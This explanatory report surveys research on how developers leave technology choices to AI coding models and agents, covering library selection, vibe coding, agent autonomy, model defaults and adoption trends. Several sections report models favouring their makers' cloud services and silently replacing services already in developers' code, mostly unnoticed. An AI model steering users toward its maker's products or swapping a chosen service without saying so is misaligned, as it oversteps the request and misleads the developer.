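A model's influence on technical decisions depends heavily on how often developers leave the choice open, as the invented example of 100 projects showed. Nobody seems to have measured that directly, but researchers have studied how developers choose libraries, what they ask models about design, how vibe coders work and how much developers trust the results.

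### Four ways to settle the same choice

Suppose the tool library's service needs somewhere to store its bookings. The developer might settle on a database in any of these ways:

| What the developer does | Example prompt | Who picks the database |
|---|---|---|
| Names the technology | "Build a booking service that stores its data in PostgreSQL." | The developer |
| Asks for options and chooses | "Compare three databases for a booking service with 300 members." | The developer, from the model's list |
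| Asks for working code and accepts the default | "Build a booking service for our tool library." | The model, and the developer sees the choice and keeps it |
| Never learns that there was a choice | "Make the booking page remember who has the drill." | The model |

The last two prompts both leave the database open, but they differ in whether the developer finds out about it afterwards, perhaps from the agent's summary or from the code. A researcher who reads only the prompts can count the open choices but can't tell how many the developers noticed.

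One prompt can also settle some choices and leave others open. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who types "a todo app with auth" and gets a database, a login system and a hosting arrangement, with no record of why each was chosen. Even the prompt that names PostgreSQL leaves the language, framework, email package and host to the model. A developer who names two of seven technologies has left most of the choices open, but those two may be the hardest to change later. Any estimate of how much developers leave to models therefore has to specify which decisions it counts.

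### How developers choose libraries without a model

Accepting a default matters more if developers would otherwise have chosen carefully. For *Selecting Third-Party Libraries*, Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 developers from 11 companies about libraries and frameworks they had recently chosen. They then asked 115 people how much each of 26 factors influenced such choices.

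Most of the interviewees followed no set procedure unless their employer required one, but their accounts shared two steps. They first searched for candidate libraries, relying on their own experience and each library's reputation, documentation and licence. Then they built small prototypes with the promising ones to see how easy each was to use and how well it fitted the rest of the system. They often repeated both steps before choosing one.

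In the survey, 62% of respondents said that a library's maturity and stability had a high influence on their choice. Ease of use came next (55%), followed by documentation (51%), the licence (45%) and active maintenance (44%). Security was at 39% and popularity at 30%.

When an agent installs a single library and builds a feature with it, the developer gets a prototype without having searched for alternatives. The developer can test whether the feature works but has nothing to compare the library with. Developers who write the code themselves soon notice if a library is awkward to use or badly documented, but they may not notice when an agent writes it. Testing the feature also won't reveal that the library has a restrictive licence or has been abandoned.

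Still, developers did not always choose carefully before they had models. One developer interviewed by Larios Vargas and colleagues said, "Our decisions are more based on emotions", and another did not check for security problems at the start. The study may make library choice look more careful than it usually is. The researchers interviewed only people with at least four years' experience who had been closely involved in choosing libraries. In their survey, they asked people how much each factor mattered, not how often they had checked it.

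Nearly all the interviewees also said that their development team's opinions influenced the choice, and one who worked in banking described a security team that inspects new libraries. That team could still reject a library that an agent had installed without the developer noticing. The volunteers who run the tool library have nobody to make this check.

The interviewees felt freer to experiment on new projects, where the language, framework and database were still undecided, and they kept adding libraries as those projects grew. On existing projects, they looked for libraries that fitted what was already there.

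### What developers ask models about design

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs in Software Design*, studied ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub. They collected 3,217 conversations from May 2023 to January 2025 and judged 291 (9%) to be about software design. They sorted the 376 tasks in these 291 conversations into nine categories and counted the rounds of question and answer in each task.

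| Design task | Number of tasks | Median rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces and protocols (how parts of a system communicate) | 73 | 3 |
| Design patterns (standard ways of arranging code) | 62 | 2 |
| Architecture | 52 | 11 |
| Data models | 43 | 4 |
| Restructuring code | 39 | 5 |
| Security | 34 | 10.5 |
| Performance | 31 | 11 |
| User interfaces | 23 | 5 |
| Dependencies between components | 19 | 12 |
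| All tasks | 376 | 5 |

Developers most often wanted knowledge about design (32% of tasks) or code that met a design requirement (30%). They asked the model to recommend a design in 24% of tasks and to check one of their own in 14%. Just over half the tasks (54%) concerned detailed design, such as how to arrange a few classes (units of code that group data with the functions that use it). Another 30% concerned the architecture.

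None of the 52 tasks in which developers asked about architecture ended after a single round, and 58% took more than ten. This looks more like asking for options than accepting a default, but a conversation can also run long because the model keeps misunderstanding the question. Wang and colleagues don't treat length as a sign of success.

The study covers the choice of particular technologies in much less detail. None of its nine categories is about choosing a language, framework or hosting service. The closest match is a group of 11 tasks (3%) in which developers chose or compared communication protocols.

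A model can also introduce a technology while answering a question about something else. In one example, a developer asked for a relational database design for a community management app, and the model replied with code for PostgreSQL. Wang and colleagues do not mention in their summary whether the developer had asked for PostgreSQL. If not, the model chose the database product as well as how to organise the data.

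Such cases are hard to count because the researchers included a conversation only if it mentioned a design pattern or discussed architecture, the organisation of code or the trade-offs between designs. If the tool library's developer had asked for a booking page and received React code without comment, that conversation would probably be among the 2,926 they left out. The 291 conversations they kept therefore mostly show what developers do when they know they are making a design decision.

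The developers also chose which conversations to make public, so routine and unsuccessful ones are probably missing. They shared the conversations in code, commits, issues, pull requests and discussions, where Wang and colleagues think early architecture decisions are less likely to appear. *An Empirical Study on Developers Shared Conversations with ChatGPT* (2024), by Hao, Hasan and colleagues, used the same kind of material, with 210 conversations from pull requests and 370 from issues. The conversations Wang and colleagues studied predate the spread of coding agents, so developers usually copied the code in themselves and had at least a chance to see what it used.

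In June 2025, Wang and colleagues also emailed a survey to 1,130 people and received 65 valid responses (5.8%). About half came from developers who had shared ChatGPT conversations on GitHub. People with strong views were probably more likely to reply.

Nine of the 65 people (14%) mentioned better technology selection when asked about the benefits of using models for design. One said that GPT had "assisted many in the selection of a new technology stack" at their company, which had very old technology. More people valued models as a better search engine (25) or for catching design flaws early (22). Since the question was open-ended, others may have had help choosing technologies without thinking to mention it.

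The nine evidently knew they had a choice to make, but some may not have made it themselves. Another participant included technology selection among the "early stage crappy jobs" that models did for them. A developer who feels this way about choosing a database may gladly accept whatever the model suggests.

### What vibe coders specify

For *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) chose five of 35 videos from YouTube and Twitch for close analysis. The five videos total more than eight hours and show programmers working on four projects while explaining what they are doing.

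Three of the four projects had a settled stack before the recorded session began. One programmer was adding features to her existing gaming website and had listed its languages, frameworks and libraries in the model's standing instructions. Another was extending an app he had already built. A third was starting a web app to help international students apply for jobs, and had chosen the stack and login method before writing any code.

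The model didn't always follow those choices. It produced documentation for an older version of his framework, Next.js, and for JavaScript, although he was using TypeScript. When the app tried to connect to PostgreSQL instead of Supabase, the database service he had chosen, he corrected the settings by hand. A developer who hadn't chosen a database would have had no reason to object to PostgreSQL.

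The remaining programmer started from an empty folder and asked for an animated diagram. The model wrote it in basic web code, using no library by default. He knew enough to notice, and remarked while the model was writing that "there should be some libraries that do these things".

The programmers mixed vague prompts with detailed ones. One said he began with "very dumb questions" and gave more detail if the model got confused. Adding detail later works well when a button is in the wrong place, because the mistake is easy to see. It works less well when the prompt doesn't name a database, because the model can pick one itself. If the app then saves its data correctly, the developer has no reason to go back and specify a database.

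An early default can also affect later code. In another video that Sarkar and Drosos describe, a user building a currency app wanted historical exchange rates for a range of dates but did not specify a range, and accepted a version that looked up one date at a time. When the user later asked for a range elsewhere in the app, the new code still fetched a single date, which the user blamed on the earlier version. Sarkar and Drosos call this "context momentum". A database chosen on the first day could have a similar effect, because the agent writes later features to fit it.

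A prompt about features can also lead a model to add technologies. Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three prompts. The version that answered questions from a prepared list had 141 lines of code and no database. The version that could also look up accounts and transfer customers to a person had 827 lines and used SQLite, a small database, though the paper's summary of that prompt doesn't mention one. Some of the extra code was necessary for the extra features, and Konrad and colleagues offer the comparison only as an illustration.

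### Who reads the code

Andrej Karpathy, the computer scientist who coined the term "vibe coding", wrote that he always accepted the model's changes and no longer read them. The programmers in the videos skimmed the code, looking at the size of each change, function names and the model's comments, and slowed down when something caught their eye. One accepted many changes within two seconds because he could see they were what he wanted. Someone reading this fast might spot an unfamiliar library, but would not learn what the alternatives were.

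These were experienced programmers who had chosen to film themselves, so they may have been more careful or more talkative than usual. Sarkar and Drosos had planned to compare programmers with non-programmers but dropped the comparison because everyone in their videos had programming experience.

*Good Vibrations?* (2025), which draws on interviews and on comments from Reddit and LinkedIn, suggests that vibe coding could make software development more accessible to people without formal training. Someone without that training might ask for React after hearing about it from a friend, but probably wouldn't recognise from the code that the model had chosen a framework. It seems plausible that novices accept more defaults than professionals and notice fewer of them, but neither study tests this.

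The available comparisons are by experience level. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 12 of the 29 people with more than five years' experience typically needed over ten rounds with a model to resolve a design issue, compared with one of the 19 people with up to three years' experience. Experienced developers may question the model's answers more or bring it harder problems.

Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* reports a February 2026 survey of almost 900 people, designed in partnership with OpenAI. When they wanted to learn something, 36% of early-career developers turned to AI first, compared with 29% of experienced ones. Experienced developers were about as likely to start with technical documentation (30%). Only 1% of respondents used AI alone. These answers are about learning, though, and developers often start learning a technology only after somebody has picked it. They may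 also read only the documentation for the framework a model chose.

### What professionals hand over to agents

Some professionals deliberately keep design decisions to themselves. In Huang and colleagues' survey, one developer said they would never use agents for "system design", and another warned that agents' architectural decisions could "come to bite back". One developer Huang and colleagues interviewed had agents draw the system's architecture to help him work out for himself where new features should go.

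A more recent paper, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Respondents rated how much independence they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For planning, 34% chose 4 or 5, the lowest share for any activity, compared with 53% for testing.

The 34% suggests that a sizeable minority of developers now give agents a lot of freedom at the stage when technical decisions come up. It is not an estimate of how many of those decisions developers leave open, because planning also includes dividing up the work and deciding what to do first.

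Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2%. An average may therefore not show whether developers behave alike. If developers leave the choice of framework open in 30% of projects, it could be that 30% of them always do so, or that all of them sometimes do.

Agents often ask for permission before they act, which gives developers a chance to notice a choice. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven kinds of action, including changes to database and deployment settings. Depending on the action, 21% to 36% often approved it without looking closely. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

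In the survey, developers who gave agents more independence in planning and architecture were also more likely to approve actions without a close look. If this also holds for technical decisions, the developers who leave the most choices to the agent are the least likely to notice what it picked. Respondents were describing their own habits, and they were not asked whether the actions they approved had settled a choice of technology.

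The sample also has problems. Wu and colleagues recruited people mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, 251 of them because the respondents finished suspiciously fast.

Many developers want a say in these decisions. In the same survey, 54% had stepped in because an agent chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. If an agent asked which database to use whenever the prompt named none, some developers would make a choice they would otherwise have left to the agent without noticing. However, a developer who says "build a booking service" may not see the missing database as an ambiguity, and may find the question annoying.

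### Whether a default feels like a decision

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked how far people trust the output of AI tools and agents in their work. There were 14,304 responses:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
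| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

This may suggest that developers leave few important decisions to models. Only 6.6% were willing to trust AI with important decisions, and more than twice as many trusted it for many tasks but not for those.

But people can only answer about decisions they recognise. A developer might honestly say that they don't trust AI with important decisions, then ask an agent to save the bookings and accept the database it uses. They think of the request as a task and don't notice that it involved choosing a database. The share of developers who leave important choices to models could therefore be higher than the 6.6%. It could also be lower, because someone may trust AI with decisions in general and still name their own framework every time.

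The most common answer, to trust output that is easy to verify, is also hard to apply to technical decisions. The developer can check in a minute that a booking is still there after restarting the service, but it is much harder to check that the database will still suit the library in two years, with more members and a new way of charging late fees. Developers may confirm that the code works and assume that the technology is a good choice too.

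Konrad and colleagues explain that such choices are easy to miss because an agent can settle the framework, database, login system and hosting in a single reply, within seconds, without documenting its reasons. They write that "almost no one" reviews these choices as architectural decisions, but they don't measure this, and the claim is probably too sweeping. The job-application developer noticed when his app tried to use the wrong database, and the banking interviewee's security team would inspect a new library regardless of who had proposed it.

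Overlooking a choice doesn't always matter, since some defaults, such as the email package, are easy to replace. But a default that seems unimportant on the first day can become important as other code comes to depend on it.

Surveys could avoid the problem by asking about particular technologies instead of decisions. Researchers could ask developers to list the language, framework, database and host of their latest project and say who first proposed each one. They could then compare the answers with the prompts, the code and any standing instructions. The standing instructions matter because a developer whose prompt names no technology may have already listed the whole stack there, as the owner of the gaming website did. Researchers could identify choices that didn't feel like decisions by looking for developers who can't name their database, or who remember choosing one that the agent introduced.

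## Which technologies models pick for a new project

Twist and colleagues tested which technologies eight models choose by default, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2. They asked each model to "write the initial code" for ten projects and collected 100 responses per project. Five projects were in Python and tested which libraries the models used, while the other five left the programming language open. Each request started a fresh session with default settings and no standing instructions. Twist and colleagues published the final version of their paper in July 2026, but all eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers now use much stronger ones.

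### Libraries and languages in the first draft

The models mostly used long-established libraries. In the web-server project, 88% of responses used Flask, a Python framework released in 2010. Only 9% used FastAPI, a framework released in 2018 whose count of GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) had been growing much faster. In the database project, every model used the library SQLAlchemy in at least 99 of its 100 responses.

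The averages don't show how much the models differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI in 48% of its web servers and Flask in 39%, while five of the eight models never used FastAPI. For a program that spreads its work over several computers, Llama 3.2 used the library Dask every time, and Qwen 2.5 Coder used its rival Ray every time.

For the language test, the researchers chose projects that Python suits poorly, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. Python programs usually run more slowly than equivalent programs in C++ or Rust and are worse at doing several things at once. Even so, the models often used Python, and none of the 4,000 responses used Rust.

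Twist and colleagues compared eight models on five projects and report that Python was the most used language in 58% of cases, or 23 of the 40 pairs of model and project. JavaScript came first in another eight. The 58% is not the share of responses written in Python, because a pair counts the same whether Python led narrowly or appeared in every response. For the trading platform, for example, Mistral 7B used Python in 53% of its responses and gave no code in the rest, while Claude 3.5 Haiku used Python in every response.

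The researchers also asked the models to rank the best languages for each project. A model's top recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of the 40 model-project pairs. The models seldom ranked Python highly for these projects and sometimes left it off the list, but still wrote the code in Python. Their library recommendations were a little closer to what they used, but the rankings by recommendation and by use were significantly correlated in only 9 of the 40 pairs.

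A developer who asks a model which language suits a project may get a different answer from one who asks for the code straight away. The model may write the code in Python because a chat reply has room for only a short sketch, which Python suits. The same model might have used C++ for a finished trading platform, but some developers build on the sketch.

### When the popular choice is a good one

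A popular default is often sensible. Twist and colleagues note that well-established libraries tend to have active maintainers and that models write more reliable code with them. Flask could easily handle a service for a tool-lending library with 300 members, and the next volunteer to maintain it is more likely to know Flask than a framework released last year. When Larios Vargas and colleagues asked developers what influenced their choice of library, maturity and stability came first.

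GitHub stars measure interest in a library, and the researchers acknowledge that they are an imperfect guide, so FastAPI's rapid growth in stars doesn't show that the models were wrong to choose Flask. To show that, the study would have needed to include a project with a requirement that FastAPI meets and Flask does not.

The evidence of poor choices is better where a model adds a library the program doesn't need, which developers then have to keep up to date. The researchers also gave the models 525 short Python tasks with known solutions. In up to 45% of the tasks where a model used NumPy, a library for numerical work, the known solution didn't use it. The prompt had told the models to use an outside library, which might have encouraged this, although other wordings gave similar results.

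The models' choices of programming language are harder to justify, because the project descriptions called for speed or direct control of the machine. A model's usual choice is most likely to cause trouble when it doesn't meet a requirement the developer has stated.

### Cloud services and the model maker's own products

Some defaults also determine which company the developer pays. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 30 kinds of program that need an outside service or library, such as speech recognition or cloud hosting. It used the Gini index to measure how unevenly each model spread its choices among providers. The index is 0 when a model uses every provider equally and approaches 1 when it nearly always uses the same one. The median index was 0.80. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google in 98.6% of its speech-recognition programs.

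A high Gini index doesn't show that a model differs from developers, who also favour a few large providers. For cloud hosting, Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the models' choices with market shares:

| Provider | Share of the models' code | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Over 30% | 32% |
| Microsoft Azure | 2% | 23% |

The models used Amazon about as often as its market share would suggest but hardly used Azure, a difference that popularity alone can't explain. Market shares usually measure spending, though, so one bank may count for more than thousands of small projects. If Azure's customers are mostly large companies with private code, its share of public code could be much lower than its market share.

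The same models sometimes replaced a service that was already in the developer's code, in 2% of about 571,000 responses. This was rarest when the developer asked for a new feature or a test (0.3%) and more common when the developer asked for bug fixes or a translation into Java. In a small test, 87% of participants did not notice the replacement and would have accepted the code.

Many companies that make models also sell cloud services. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models linked to Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba favour their own maker's services. They counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's because of the companies' partnership. For comparison, they ran three models from companies with no services in the test. If a Google model used Google's services in 60% of programs and the comparison models did so in 40%, the bias would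 be 20 percentage points. The comparison is needed because a Google model may choose Google's service simply because it is the most popular.

Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias towards their maker when they wrote code from a single prompt. The researchers then had seven of the ten work as agents, each building a set of ten files, and all seven favoured their maker. These three had the largest biases, in percentage points:

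| Model | Single prompt | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | +7.9 | +18.2 |

The larger task does not fully explain the increase. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same ten files in a single reply, without an agent's tools, it used Google's services 43% of the time, compared with 79% as an agent. Catal and colleagues do not know why, and they stress that their results are not evidence of intent. A model's training data may contain more examples of its maker's products, and the competing services were not equally mature.

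They also found that models tended to keep using the provider they chose in the first file. Four of the later files did unrelated jobs, such as translating text, for which any provider would have worked. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, it chose Google services about 90% of the time in those four files. The researchers then supplied a first file that used a particular provider, and three models mostly stayed with that provider, especially if it was their own maker.

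If the tool library's agent sends reminders through one company's cloud, it may well store the photographs of drills there too. The volunteers then need only one account and get one bill, but they have more to move to another provider if the company raises its prices.

### What coding agents install

Tests of coding agents are closer to what developers do now. Ong and Vikati gave Claude Code four small starter projects: a web application, a Python service, a website that runs entirely in the browser, and a command-line tool. They wrote 100 prompts, such as "add user authentication" or "how do i deploy this?", with five wordings for each of 20 categories. They ran every suitable prompt three times with each of three Claude models and restored the project after every run.

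The agent made a clear main choice in 2,073 of the 2,430 responses. In 136 others (about 6%) it asked the developer a question instead, for example about how much traffic to expect. In some categories nearly all its choices were the same:

| Category | Most common choice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting for the two JavaScript web projects | Vercel | 100% |
| Running tests and releases automatically | GitHub Actions | 94% |
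| Payments | Stripe | 91% |
| Ready-made buttons, menus and forms | shadcn/ui | 90% |
| Hosting for the Python service | Railway | 82% |
| Switches for turning features on and off | Custom code | 69% |
| Logging in | Custom code | 48% |

The choice of host depended on the project's language. A model that picks Python for a new service may therefore make Railway a more likely host, without the developer having considered either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were never the agent's main choice for hosting, although Amazon was the most common choice in Zhang and colleagues' cloud-hosting test. That test used older models writing short pieces of Python, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

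Claude Code wrote its own solution in 252 cases, or 12% of its clear choices. Custom code appeared in 12 of the 20 categories and was the top choice in only three, according to the original report. Ong's essay on how agents choose a stack overstates this by calling custom code the top choice in all 12.

The three models usually agreed, but they differed on a few tools. For connecting JavaScript code to a database, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the library Prisma 79% of the time, while the newer Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, a more recent library. These percentages come from at most 15 responses per model, so they are imprecise, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. For background jobs in the Python service, Sonnet 4.5 always used the long-established Celery and Opus 4.6 never did.

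The 2024 models in Twist and colleagues' tests generally fell back on old and popular tools, but newer models often chose newer ones. The experiments tested different kinds of decision, though, because Claude Code started with a language and framework already in place. Researchers do not seem to have repeated the language test with the agents of late 2026, so we don't know whether those agents would use Rust for the trading platform.

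Amplifying repeated its test with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Custom code made up 21.4% of clear choices, up from 11% with Sonnet 4.5. The change was greatest for caching, which means storing results so that the program doesn't have to compute them again. Sonnet 4.5 usually added Redis, a separate program that stores them, and never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 wrote its own 57% of the time. Fable 5 still used Stripe for every payment system and GitHub Actions for every automated test setup.

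Amplifying argues that stronger models build more components themselves because they can. This is plausible, since a simple cache is much easier to write than a payment network. But the two models that built the most also had training data up to January 2026, five months later than the others, so newer data may have contributed. Another possible cause is that some services require an account. In one response, Fable 5's stated reason for writing a login system was that the database service Supabase needed an account that only a person could create. That may not be the real reason, but having to sign up is a practical obstacle for an agent working alone.

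When an agent writes custom code for the tool library, the volunteers avoid a new dependency, but there is no outside team to find and fix mistakes. A mistake in a cache would probably lead to an out-of-date list of drills at worst, while one in the login system could expose members' addresses.

### How much the choice of agent matters

Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code the same prompts and projects. The two agents had the same most common choice in 7 of 12 categories. That choice was to write custom code in 6 of the 7, and to use an outside tool in only one.

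Ong deliberately included two kinds of tool in which the agents' makers own a product. OpenAI had bought Statsig, a service for testing new features, and Codex recommended it in 27% of the relevant responses, while Claude Code never made it the main choice. Anthropic owns Bun, which Claude Code recommended for running JavaScript in 63% of responses, compared with 13% for Codex. This resembles the bias that Catal and colleagues found and extends the evidence to Anthropic, whose models they did not test.

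However, the result for Bun comes from only 30 responses per agent, and at least one prompt asked for "something faster", which is Bun's main selling point. Ong also warns that the figures don't show a motive, because differences in documentation or training data could produce the same gaps.

In a larger test, the marketing firm Armature ran 16,893 sessions with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor and published 5,292 of them, according to Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026). Its prompts imitated four kinds of developer, from a vibe coder who describes a symptom to an engineer at a large company who adds legal requirements. Another model played the developer in each session and answered the agent's questions.

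All three agents chose the same product for the same task in only 42% of cases. For adding a voice assistant, each agent chose a different product most often. They agreed on some products, such as Stripe, which they chose in about nine in ten payment tasks. PayPal came up in 139 sessions, but they never chose it. Pinggy also reports that Claude Code wrote its own solution in 19% of the relevant sessions, about twice the rate of the other two agents.

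Results like these depend on what the researchers count as a choice. In Armature's test, 66% of database choices went to Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. In Amplifying's tests, the most common answer was PostgreSQL, often with no host named. The two firms could record the same answer from an agent differently, one as a company and the other as a free technology that many companies offer.

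Armature sells marketing services to companies that want agents to choose their products. Like Amplifying, it gains customers if agents' choices seem important and easy to influence. Pinggy's account gives few details of how Armature decided which sessions to publish, and it gives the number of test projects as 75 in one place and 51 in another. The academic studies do not come from companies selling such services, and they also found strong defaults that vary between models, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

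### Where the defaults come from

The usual explanation is that a model repeats what was common in its training data. This fits the dominance of Flask, and also the newer Claude models' move to newer tools, since their data included more code written with those tools. It fits the preference for Python less well, because, as Twist and colleagues point out, Python only recently became the leading language on GitHub by number of contributors. They think AI companies may select extra Python for training or reward it in later stages. The companies rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders can't check.

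The prompt also affects which technologies models pick. Ong and Vikati found that rewording a request left the most common choice unchanged about 76% of the time. Changing the project had a greater effect, as with Vercel and Railway. Amplifying also reports that the same questions led to different choices in English and Chinese, even in the same projects. The training data might explain this, since Chinese developers may write about different tools.

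The software around a model also affects what it picks. Ong notes that Codex's online workspace came with certain languages and tools installed and had no network access while it ran. This made the installed tools easier for the agent to use than others. OpenAI's advice to developers on using GPT-5 also suggested particular web technologies, including React and Tailwind. In some products, the maker has largely made the choice in advance. Amplifying found that Dots, an OpenAI agent that builds apps, publishes them on OpenAI's own platform by default.

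What agents read on the web can also influence their choices. Armature recorded web searches in 94% of Codex sessions, 67% of Cursor sessions and about 30% of Claude Code sessions. Agents regularly chose a competitor over the email service Mailgun after reading that Mailgun's free plan kept records for only one day. A developer might reasonably have made the same decision, but because agents rely on these pages, a company can change an agent's choice by rewriting one, without waiting for a new model.

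No study has separated these causes. To do so, researchers would have to vary one cause at a time, for example by running the same model with and without web search, or in workspaces with different tools installed.

### Choices in existing projects

If most technical decisions happen at the start of a project, we would expect agents to rarely add new libraries later. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests by five agents in 1,832 public projects. It distinguishes importing a library, which means using it in a particular file, from adding a dependency, which means putting a new library on the project's official list.

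Agents imported at least one library in 29.5% of the pull requests but added a dependency in only 1.3%. These 345 pull requests added an average of about six dependencies each. Twist and Zhang found that much of the variety in the added dependencies came from a few pull requests that created new projects and needed many libraries at once. The other additions were often tools for testing or checking code, which are fairly easy to replace.

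This is consistent with agents mostly reusing what a project already has and making most of their choices when they create something new. But it doesn't prove that choices cluster at the start, because the researchers did not compare newer projects with older ones, or agents with human developers. Human developers, too, may add dependencies in very few of their pull requests, especially if most are small fixes. Agents may avoid new libraries because they have trouble installing them, or may write their own code instead, as Claude Code often did in Amplifying's tests.

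The sample also leaves out the start of most projects, because it covers only projects with more than 100 GitHub stars and few have that many in their first week. Like GitHub's own counts of pull requests, it misses first files that developers commit directly. The method may also have missed some new dependencies. It found them in just 9 of 7,480 pull requests in JavaScript and TypeScript, where small outside packages are very common.

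The agents imported 3,988 different outside libraries, which seems to contradict the narrow choices in Twist and colleagues' earlier tests. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents use a wider range because they can read the whole project. That is probably right, but it means much of the variety comes from the projects. An agent that imports an obscure library because 20 other files already use it is following someone else's decision, and it might still choose Flask every time it starts a project from scratch.

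*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly existing code influences four recent agents. The tests used a small web service and six choices that don't affect whether the code works, such as whether to send an ID as a number or as text. With no examples to follow, all four agents preferred the same option for each choice. When the researchers rewrote the existing code to use the other option, the agents followed it in 359 of 360 trials.

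The researchers had told the agents to follow the project's conventions, so the agents may have done so more than usual. But many teams give the same instruction, and the version of Claude Code's standing instructions that Ong quoted also included it. The examples also had to be closely related to the new work. When the agents added a feature for tasks, they adopted a pattern in 96% of trials if the three example files were about tasks, compared with 4% if the files were about projects.

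These were small matters of style, and an agent might behave differently when choosing a library. Still, the result supports Ong's argument that a model's defaults matter most when a project has no code yet.

### Ways to change a default

Ong advised putting the choice in the project's rules file. Zhu and colleagues tested written rules that called for a new approach in four open-source projects where the existing code did the opposite. Without a rule, none of 120 attempts both worked and used the new approach. With a rule in the file that the agent reads before it starts, 117 did. In their own test project, a rule with explicit priority over existing code succeeded in 59 of 60 trials, while a code example without a rule succeeded in 38.

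That is much better than Sharma's experience, in which agents ignored written rules. One reason may be that Zhu and colleagues tested one clear rule at a time, while real instruction files can contain dozens. They also tested rules about coding patterns, so a rule about which database to use might work less well, although "use PostgreSQL" seems easy to follow.

Rules only help developers who know what they want. The tool library's volunteers could write "ask before adding a paid service" without knowing anything about databases, but they could not write a sensible rule for choosing one. Making the model consider more options would help them more.

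Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model to be fair and objective, or to reason step by step, did not make its choice of providers noticeably more even. Asking for five versions with different services made the choice more even, lowering the Gini index by 0.10 on average, but the developer then has five programs to read. Catal and colleagues added a neutral list of alternative services to some prompts, and the models still favoured their own makers' services.

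 The researchers varied the order of the list, so no service had the advantage of always coming first.

It is easier to stop models from replacing a service that is already in the code. Zhang and colleagues tested this on prompts that included many known to cause replacements. Telling the model to keep the named service cut the replacement rate from about 30% to 10%. That is a large improvement, but a developer might expect the model to follow such a specific instruction every time.

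Searching the web for current documentation could help with tools newer than a model's training data. The three agents in Armature's test searched at very different rates, but they also ran different models, so the comparison doesn't show whether searching changed what they chose. Search may also replace a bias towards common tools with a bias towards tools from companies that write good web pages.

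*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) describes a planned, more direct test of several remedies. Claude Code and Codex will build five programs, including a web server and a message broker (a program that passes messages between other programs), in both Python and JavaScript. At each of five stages, the agent will either use an outside library or write the code itself.

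Lulla and Zhang will compare agents without special instructions to agents with a preference, a ban, a list of approved libraries or a tool for finding libraries. They fixed their nine hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the remedies that work. They will also check whether the agent tells the developer about every library it adds, and whether asking it to do so makes its reports more complete.

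## Whether models' choices change which technologies are used

If models' defaults influence many projects, some technologies should be gaining users faster than they otherwise would. GitHub thinks this is already happening. In GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)*, Andrea Griffiths describes "convenience loops", in which a developer finds that AI works smoothly with a language and so uses that language again. When enough developers do the same, the industry moves towards it.

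### TypeScript and the case for convenience loops

GitHub's main example is TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, which means developers can state what type of value each variable holds. If the tool library's code says that the count of drills must be a number, a checker can reject code that puts text there before the program runs. GitHub argues that types limit what a model can plausibly write and catch some of its mistakes early.

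In August 2025, TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript to become the most used language on GitHub. According to Slashdot's *TypeScript Overtakes Python and JavaScript To Claim Top Spot on GitHub*, it had 2,636,006 contributors that month, 66% more than a year earlier.

GitHub's October 2025 Octoverse report gives another reason for the growth. Nearly every major front-end framework now creates new projects in TypeScript by default. Slashdot lists Next.js, SvelteKit and Angular among them. Anyone who ran one of their standard setup commands in 2025 got TypeScript, whether or not they used a model.

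If types were the main attraction, other typed languages should have grown quickly too. GitHub's figures allow a rough check:

| Language | Typed | Growth in contributors | New repositories in a year | Growth in new repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | Yes | 67% | 5.4 million | 78% |
| Python | Optional | 49% | 9.3 million | 53% |
| JavaScript | No | 25% | 9.3 million | 15% |
| C# | Yes | 22% | 1.5 million | 11% |
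| Java | Yes | 21% | 3.5 million | 9% |

Java and C# gained contributors less than half as fast as Python, where types are optional. The number of developers on GitHub grew by roughly a quarter that year, faster than the number of Java or C# contributors. The frameworks' defaults explain this pattern better, because they favour TypeScript but not Java. The comparison isn't decisive, though, since large companies use a lot of Java and C# and are slow to change languages.

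TypeScript could also have grown without anyone changing their preferences. Nearly 80% of new developers on GitHub use Copilot in their first week. If AI tools attract beginners who want to build websites, web languages such as TypeScript gain contributors.

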